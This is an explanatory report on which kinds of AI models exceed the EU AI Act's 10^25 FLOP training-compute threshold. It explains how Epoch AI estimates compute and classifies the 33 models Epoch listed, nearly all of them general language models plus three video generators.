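# What kinds of AI models are known to exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute

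## Why does the mix of models above 10^25 FLOP matter?

Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states treat a large amount of training computation as a first sign that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer whose general-purpose model crosses it must notify the European Commission and take on safety duties that developers of smaller models do not have. But the threshold measures only the amount of computation, which could go into a chatbot, a video generator or a model of protein structures. Whether the rules reach the models lawmakers had in mind depends on what developers train at this scale.

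### What training compute is, and why regulators count it

An AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters until its output improves. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, which computers store with a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

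In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips run below their rated speed during training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They call their assumed rental price rather optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and all experiments before the final run.

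There is some disagreement about which operations to count. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts all the computation used to raise a model's capabilities before release. This includes pre-training (the main training run), generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected examples). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance is based on it, developers fine-tune the same model many times, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total as of 2024. The largest addition they knew of then was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. The choice can still matter in close cases. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is below the EU threshold, but adding 14% for fine-tuning puts it above.

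Regulators like training compute as a measure partly because it is available early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned design and amount of data, and can calculate it before releasing the model. Companies already work out the figure for budgeting. Test results on a model's abilities are available later, and the number of users is known later still. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design.

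Compute is also an attractive basis for a threshold because it has tracked capability. As developers use more of it, a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions miss, falls along a fairly regular curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails when more people rely on it. A developer who trims compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a less capable model, so evasion is rather self-defeating as long as the training method stays the same.

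However, training algorithms keep improving, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Particular abilities also don't improve evenly as loss falls. Researchers have found that larger models do worse on some tasks, and other abilities seem to appear in jumps. In 2024, Heim and Koessler forecast that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual, assuming that pre-training remains important.

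### From a general model to a presumption

The 10^25 FLOP figure comes at the end of a series of definitions in the AI Act, starting with "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

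The same article defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as one "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread through the many products built on the model. The Commission can also put a model in this class by its own decision, using a separate set of criteria.

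Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026). The provider may contest this presumption by arguing, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the presumption stands, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

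Because the Act tests for generality first, the presumption doesn't apply to narrow models, on paper at least, however much compute their developers used. The capabilities in question also change as the most advanced models do. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Heim and Koessler read the definition the same way, arguing that legislators would have named a date if they had meant the best models of that date. The 10^25 threshold, however, changes only when the Commission amends it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but as of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

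The three US state laws set their line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations:

- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of foundation models above that figure, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).
- New York's RAISE Act covers models above the same figure when developers make them available in the state, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out.
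- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same figure and adds yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

These laws also use generality as their starting criterion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), a foundation model in California must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The bill text published by the New York State Senate sets the same conditions.

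### Three ways to cover the wrong model

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers models that do not carry the risk lawmakers wrote it to address. This can happen in three ways above a compute threshold. A change in the law that fixes one can leave the others in place, so it is a mistake to discuss them as a single problem, as people tend to do. The examples below are invented.

Suppose a drug company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. The model cannot write computer code or draft a fraudulent email, and tests designed for chatbots would give a regulator no information about it. If regulators firmly apply the definition of generality, they can exclude the model without changing the 10^25 threshold.

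A protein model may carry dangers of its own, but a general compute threshold is a poor way to find them. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set a separate US threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds make sense. They found little research on scaling laws in biology, where data quality matters more, and biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many developers. They also distinguish single-task tools from language models focused on biology, which can serve many purposes within the field. The generality of these language models is a matter of degree, so it is less clear whether the definition covers them.

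Suppose a film company trains a video generator with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The generator produces only video, but users can ask for clips on any subject. It is unclear whether making a cartoon, a mock news broadcast and a product advertisement counts as a wide range of distinct tasks or as one task performed on different subjects. The American phrase "generality of output" seems to lean towards excluding the generator, while the European wording could support either reading. A ruling on that point would help, together with duties that fit the harm, which for video is chiefly convincing fakes. The AI Act has a chapter on transparency about AI-made content, and those duties do not depend on training compute.

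The remaining case is a chatbot that a company trained in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It was among the best in the world at the time, but by 2026 many cheaper systems outperform it. It is now a below-frontier model, meaning that it is no longer among the most advanced. It is clearly general, so tightening the definition would not exclude it. Its age alone causes the problem. Heim and Koessler placed the 2024 frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and reported that the compute of notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that pace held, the largest runs two years later would be sixteen times bigger, and a model that had barely crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would have less than a tenth of their training compute.

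Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt the old chatbot, which was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still cover a protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would also exempt a new chatbot trained with the same compute as the old one but much better methods. Telling the two chatbots apart takes a test of capabilities. A model also doesn't become harmless by falling behind the frontier. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, so an old model may have unused potential. They describe covering models below the frontier as a very cautious policy that gives a large margin of safety but carries the greatest risk of burdening developers whose models turn out not to be dangerous.

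### The first-filter argument

SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Critics argued that unless regulators could add other metrics as the technology developed, the threshold might cover routine work behind the frontier while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

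The underlying objection is that compute is only an indirect measure of the risk regulators care about. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" because compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to the harm it may do. They conclude that a compute threshold should never determine whether a developer may go ahead with a risky step.

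Heim and Koessler accept all of this but argue that a crude measure can still do a first sorting. They say compute should be used to set aside the large majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Evaluations of the remaining models should then decide which safety measures a developer must keep and which can lapse as unnecessary. Koessler co-wrote both papers, so the criticism is closer to an acknowledged weakness in one position than to a dispute between two camps.

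The argument seems to me a sound defence of using compute at all, since the better measures are harder to take and mostly come too late. It is a less complete answer to over-inclusion. Whether a filter is tolerable depends on how many models it catches by mistake and on what happens to their developers before those models are cleared. Heim and Koessler have a reservation about what the EU requires of developers at this stage. The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model may appear to go beyond what a first filter should trigger, although they think codes of practice could soften this by fitting the measures to the results of evaluations.

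The mix of models above 10^25 FLOP shows how often the threshold catches models by mistake. If nearly all of them are current, general chatbots, the presumption is working as intended. If many are older chatbots, that would suggest the threshold is out of date. If many are video generators, much would depend on how the phrase "distinct tasks" is interpreted. The last full public list, from mid-2025, has 33 models. The question is how many of the models that actually exceed the threshold belong to each type.

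## How do public databases estimate training compute?

The mid-2025 list of 33 models comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute. Few of the developers have published a compute figure, so Epoch estimated most of the numbers from what the companies had disclosed. For eight models it gave no number, only a judgement that the training run was probably above 10^25 FLOP. Which models appear on the list therefore depends on how accurate these estimates are and which models Epoch checked.

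### What the database contains

Epoch's database has more than 3,700 entries, the oldest from the 1950s. The conditions for entry in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* are modest: reliable documentation must exist, the system must learn from data, and somebody must actually have trained it. Within the whole, Epoch marks out some smaller sets:

- Notable models have more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or a high training cost (over $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is greater).
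- Frontier models ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). In Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, the cut-off is the top five.
- Large-scale models took at least 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold.

The frontier label describes a model's rank on its release date, so GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still qualifies. Identifying below-frontier models requires current test scores instead.

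Each entry also has a broad domain label, such as language or vision, and narrower task labels, which Epoch's staff assign with a flowchart. These labels describe the data a model handles and the tasks it performs, but they don't determine whether it is general in the legal sense. Epoch's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts some models for predicting protein sequences as language models, because a protein can be written as a string of letters. It lists Galactica, which handles both ordinary language and biology, under both domains. Anyone who filters the database for "language" gets both chatbots and some specialist tools, and has to separate them by hand.

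Only 1,429 of the 3,731 entries (38%) have a figure for training compute. Companies that sell access to their models tend to keep the details private, so the gaps are concentrated among commercial products.

The best known of the other public tables, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, takes its figures from Epoch, so agreement between the two is not evidence of accuracy. It adds a colour code that separates compute reported by developers from compute estimated by Epoch. Epoch says that the UK government and the Stanford AI Index, a widely read annual report, cite its research. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, discussed below, also follows Epoch's method.

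*Hugging Carbon* (2026) is a more independent effort. It estimates the emissions from training models hosted on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models. To do this, it estimates compute for thousands of models whose developers left out details. Most of the largest models are not open, so the repository does not include them. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which should eventually help, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by October 2026.

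### Estimates from disclosed details

Some developers report their models' training compute. Inflection AI, for example, put the figure for Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in a blog post. When the developer doesn't report it, Epoch prefers to estimate it by counting the operations in training.

A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of a word. For each token in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or:

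training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on its data twice, every token counts twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* also warns that some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch counts them as two, so mixing the conventions will put an estimate off by a factor of two.

Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper gives the same figure, according to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of Epoch's entries.

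The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token, but many recent models don't. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a benchmark. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

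*UberWeb* (2026) gives another such case, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. Its training compute comes out at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas using the full parameter count would have given about 4.1 × 10^25. So if a developer announces only a total parameter count, outsiders can't tell whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware route multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, is a good test because Meta disclosed enough for both methods. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation:

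1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% more. The two estimates are close, and the difference has no legal effect because the model is far below 10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the least certain part of the calculation. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, so a wrong guess within that range can change the estimate by a factor of up to 1.7. A chip's speed also depends on how many digits it keeps for each number, and a developer may not say which format it used. Nvidia reported training Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100 chips at 41–42% utilisation but left out the training time, so Epoch counted operations instead and got 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take about 84 days on the full cluster, which is plausible but doesn't independently confirm the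 estimate.

The European Commission (2025) offers developers the same two methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, shows a developer applying them to its own models. The larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper also gives a figure of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP for 100% utilisation, which is the most the chips could have performed during the run. A developer this far below the threshold can rely on that upper bound without measuring utilisation.

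The EU's total can be higher than Epoch's for the same model because the EU also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Epoch's total covers pre-training, including that of any existing model the developer started from. One page of Epoch's documentation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while another includes it in the total. The documentation doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

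If a developer discloses only what it spent on training, Epoch AI divides that cost by the rental price of a chip-hour, then applies the hardware formula to the resulting chip-hours. For Mistral AI's Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known cost with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on the price used. For example, $20 million spent on H100 chips running at 40% utilisation would buy 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, but 0.7 × 10^25 at $4, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch converted that to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed a value near the middle, 3.4 × 10^25.

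### Estimates from test scores

Seven of the 33 figures come mainly from benchmark imputation, which means estimating a model's compute from its test scores. Epoch used it for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers disclosed almost nothing. It has four steps:

1. Collect scores on standard tests, for the model in question and for models with known compute. The tests include MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.
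2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute. Scores start low, rise as compute grows and level off near the maximum.
3. Find the model's score on each curve and read off the compute that goes with it.
4. Take the median of these readings across all the tests.

The method works only if the models on the curve and the model being estimated turn compute into performance about equally well. Because training methods improve, an old curve would overestimate a newer model's training compute. To reduce this error, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because the result would probably have been too high. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer,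 so their scores depend on more than their training. Most leading models in 2026 work this way, so the method is of little use for them.

Epoch checked the method by fitting the curves without a model whose compute is known, then comparing the estimate for that model with the true figure. It repeated the check with the whole Llama 3 family left out.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) |
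|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to be useful for ranking models across several orders of magnitude, but it is a serious problem at a fixed threshold. The method put Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama model above 10^25 FLOP, although both are below it. It put no model below the threshold that was actually above it, and five of the seven estimates were too high. Seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, but they give some reason to suspect that imputation adds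 more models to the list than it removes.

Errors of this size make the imputed figures on the list less certain. Claude 3 Opus is estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an error of 2.2 times would bring it down to 0.7 × 10^25. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would stay above the threshold after an average error but not a fivefold one. Of the seven, only GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would stay above it after a fivefold error. Epoch has other evidence for some of the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which is consistent with a run above 10^25 FLOP.

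### How certain the figures are

Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence and, according to its *Changelog*, has defined the grades as 90% intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of three either way, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. If these intervals are taken literally, a Confident estimate must exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to be above the EU threshold of 10^25. A Likely estimate must exceed 10^26, and a Speculative one 3.1 × 10^26.

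Those grades are too coarse to use this way, though. Each grade applies to whichever of the compute, parameter and dataset figures is least certain, so it can overstate the doubt about compute. GPT-4's Speculative grade, for example, would imply a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's own calculation gives a much narrower range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a central estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. GPT-4 is a standard example of a model above 10^25 FLOP and very probably is one, but because even the narrower range starts below that threshold, outsiders can't rule out that it used less.

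The list of 33 models has its own precision labels, which don't always match the database's. Nine models are labelled high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Doubao-pro, a language model from ByteDance, is high-precision on the list but Speculative in *Compute-intensive models*. Speculative seems the right label, because both inputs to the estimate are guesses, although Epoch used the same formula as for Llama 3.1 405B. The 500 billion parameters come from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. For the token count, Epoch started from a reported 500 terabytes of data, assumed that ByteDance used a tenth of it and converted that tenth into 8.35 trillion tokens.

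Some estimates near the threshold are judgement calls. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch listed it at 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that it outperforms Inflection-2 and so probably took at least as much compute. That is a sensible guess, but better training methods could explain the higher scores too. Epoch also named 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, either because the intervals around their estimates include the threshold or because there were too few details to estimate their compute.

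### Where Epoch looked

Epoch searched three main sources for models above 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed every recent release from companies with enough chips for a run this large (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked briefly at other developers in its database. It also checked language benchmarks and leaderboards, where any model that at least matched the weakest of three known large models (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) became a candidate. It set a lower threshold for Chinese leaderboards. Finally, it reviewed the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

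This is a good way to find general language models. Developers want high scores on these tests and publish them, so even a little-known company is likely to show up. Anthropic isn't among the seven companies that Epoch reviewed exhaustively, but five of its models are on the list. Open models are even easier, because anyone can look up their parameter counts, and many developers disclose the amount of training data.

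Image and video generators aren't evaluated with language tests, so Epoch examined the leading services by hand. It judged them by user preferences and the developer's chips, and compared video generators with Meta's Movie Gen. This method could easily miss a mediocre generator trained with a lot of compute. Epoch also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models and found none at this scale. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes a separate dataset for biology, which gives some reason to trust the result in that field. The result for audio is less certain, since Epoch says its coverage there is probably worse than for language and vision.

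The models most likely to be missing from public databases are specialised ones that a company built for its own use or sells to other businesses. Rahman and colleagues, who searched for models above 10^23 FLOP, went well beyond leaderboards, running news searches in 15 languages besides English and finding many unfamiliar models through Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They still warned that developers of cybersecurity and business software, such as the security firm Darktrace, often disclose no technical details. It is often unclear whether such a product contains its own model or passes requests to another company's. Public databases also cannot include models that their developers never announce.

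A language model built for one industry is also harder for this search to find. Its developer has little reason to submit it to a general test, and if someone did, it might score too low to become a candidate. A general model whose developer used its compute badly might also score too low. So the search can establish that a specialised model above 10^25 FLOP exists, but a failure to find one is weaker evidence that none does. Cost limits how many models the search can miss. At the scale Heim and Koessler describe, such a run needs thousands of chips for weeks, and Epoch checked most of the companies known to have that many. A missing model is therefore more likely to be an internal project at a large technology company than the work of an unknown start-up.

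### What counts as one model

Epoch AI counts training runs and does not separately count most versions derived from them. Different releases of Llama 3.1 405B count as one model, including versions fine-tuned by other companies. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The report notes that some policy frameworks may count each deployed version separately, which would give higher totals. Epoch justified its rule by citing discussions of the AI Act, which suggested that a fine-tuned version would not be regulated separately unless it significantly changed the risk.

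Training compute is harder to estimate for reasoning models because their scores are a weak indicator of it. Epoch therefore judged OpenAI's o1 and o3 by the model they probably started from. It assumed this model was at least as capable as GPT-4o, considered OpenAI's computing resources, and listed both o1 and o3 without a compute figure. It left out the smaller versions, such as o3-mini, which it judged were probably below the threshold.

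Epoch counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one entry but lists o1 and GPT-4o separately. If OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, the same rule would merge those two. OpenAI hasn't said which base model it used, so Epoch can't apply the rule, and the total of 33 may count some training runs twice. Any duplicates would be general language models, so they would slightly overstate that category's share of the list.

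Epoch's rule about fine-tuned versions has a larger effect on specialised models. If a law firm fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to draft contracts, the result would be a specialised model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Meta. Epoch wouldn't count that model, so its list can only contain specialised models whose developers paid for a very large training run of their own.

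## How many models are known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and what kinds are they?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Thirty are language models, all of them general-purpose except Aramco Metabrain, which the Saudi oil company Aramco built for its own operations. The other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Epoch judged that no image generator had reached that scale, and it found no audio, biology or game-playing models that had.

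The table gives the whole list, with the largest estimates first. The last eight are the models that Epoch included without giving a figure.

| Model | Developer | Kind | Estimate (FLOP) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | General language | 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | General language | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | General language | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
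| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | General language | 5.2 × 10^25 | High |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | General language | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | General language | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | General language | 3.8 × 10^25 | High |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | General language | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | General language | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
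| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | General language | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | General language | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| Grok-2 | xAI | General language | 3.0 × 10^25 | High |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | General language | 2.5 × 10^25 | High |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | General language | 2.2 × 10^25 | Low |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | General language | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | General language | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
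| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | General language | 1.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | General language | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | General language | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Zhipu AI | General language | 1.2 × 10^25 | High |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | General language | 1.1 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | General language | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
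| Aramco Metabrain | Aramco | Company-specific language | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | General language | 1.0 × 10^25 | High |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | General language | 1.0 × 10^25 | Low |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | General language | none | Speculative |
| o1 | OpenAI | General language | none | Speculative |
| o3 | OpenAI | General language | none | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google DeepMind | General language | none | Speculative |
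| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | General language | none | Speculative |
| Sora | OpenAI | Video generator | none | Speculative |
| Veo 2 | Google DeepMind | Video generator | none | Speculative |
| Veo 3 | Google DeepMind | Video generator | none | Speculative |

The kinds of model and the precision labels line up in a way that matters for the whole question:

| Kind | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
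|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 9 | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| Company-specific language models | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Video generators | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Image, audio, biology and game-playing models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 14 | 10 | 33 |

All three video generators are speculative and have no figure, so no model outside language has a numerical estimate above 10^25 FLOP.

How many models are "known" to exceed the threshold therefore depends on the standard of evidence. The developers of Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 405B published their own compute figures. Nine estimates are high-precision, and 25 models have at least a rough figure. Epoch judges that another eight models exceed the threshold, which brings the total to 33. All the video generators are among those eight.

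Some of the language models might not exceed the threshold either. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate of about a fifth would put any of them below it. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but the AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25, so the unrounded figure is needed to tell whether the model qualifies. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch compiled the list, so that model's figure is preliminary.

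Twelve companies trained the 33 models on the list, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The two companies with video generators on the list also have 11 general language models between them. No company on the list trains only media generators.

### Why the "multimodal" label misleads

Sorting these models by Epoch's own labels would give a different answer. *Compute-intensive models* labels ten of the 16 entries with the largest estimates "Multimodal", meaning that they handle more than one type of data. If multimodal models did not count as language models, only six of the 16 would remain. The ten include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Grok-3, which are chatbots that can also take in pictures.

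The task labels are worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are all labeled "Image generation". The label is accurate for GPT-4o, since OpenAI trained it on text, images and sound together and it can reply in any of the three. But people mostly use GPT-4o to read and write text, and Epoch estimated its training compute from tests of language ability. This report classes it as a general language model because images are not its main output.

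The image generation label is hard to defend for GPT-4. The abstract in the same database entry describes a model that accepts images and text and produces text. Epoch also believes that GPT-4's separate image data used much less of the compute budget than its text. Filtering the database for image generation would suggest that several image generators exceed 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch's review found none.

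When a developer trains one model on text, images and sound at once, as with GPT-4o, outsiders can't tell how much of the compute went to each, so "language model" is a looser description than it was in 2023. This probably doesn't matter for the legal test, because a model that also handles images and speech performs a wider range of tasks and is more clearly general-purpose.

### The 22 models Epoch could not rule out

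Besides the 33, Epoch AI identified 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out. It mentions two of them, Kling and Seedance, which are video generators from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance. The types of the other 20 are less clear. Three general language models illustrate what could fit, though they may not be on Epoch's list. Amazon's Nova Pro has a speculative estimate of 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough for a wide interval to reach the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and Mistral AI's Mistral Medium 3 had good scores but no compute estimate.

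The 22 make it possible to put limits on the share of models above 10^25 FLOP that are not language models:

| Assumption | Not language models | All models above 10^25 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three listed video generators qualifies | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Epoch's list is right as published | 3 | 33 | 9% |
| Kling and Seedance qualify as well | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| All 22 qualify, and the other 20 are language models | 5 | 55 | 9% |
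| All 22 qualify, and none is a language model | 25 | 55 | 45% |

The last row is close to impossible. It contradicts Epoch's belief that each of the 22 is below the threshold. It also requires about 20 more very large models for images, video, sound or science, fields where Epoch looked for models at this scale and found hardly any. Epoch thought the leading video generators other than Sora and Veo were all below 10^25 FLOP, and it singled out Kling and Seedance because they perform so well.

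Even in the extreme case, language models remain the majority. It is easier to imagine a smaller shift, such as seven more non-language models and no more language models, which would raise the non-language share to a quarter (10 of 40).

The share of non-language models could also rise if some of the listed language models used less training compute than Epoch estimated. Twelve of them have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less. If all 12 were below the threshold and the three video generators were above it, the share would be 3 of 21, or 14%. This is unlikely, because it would require accepting the weakest evidence on the list while rejecting better evidence. A reasonable estimate from the mid-2025 record is that between none and about one in seven of the models above 10^25 FLOP were not language models.

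### The mix at 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues used a lower threshold, which gives a larger sample, and found 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 69 (85%) were language models, five were vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, and seven (9%) were other models that learned from images, sound or games. The 69 include some models for protein sequences, so the number of general language models was somewhat lower.

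The 9% in the 2024 sample matches the share of video generators at the 10^25 FLOP threshold (three of 33) only by coincidence. The seven models counted in the 2024 sample all had compute estimates, while none of the three video generators does. Among models with estimates, the shares are 7 of 81 above 10^23 FLOP and 0 of 25 above 10^25.

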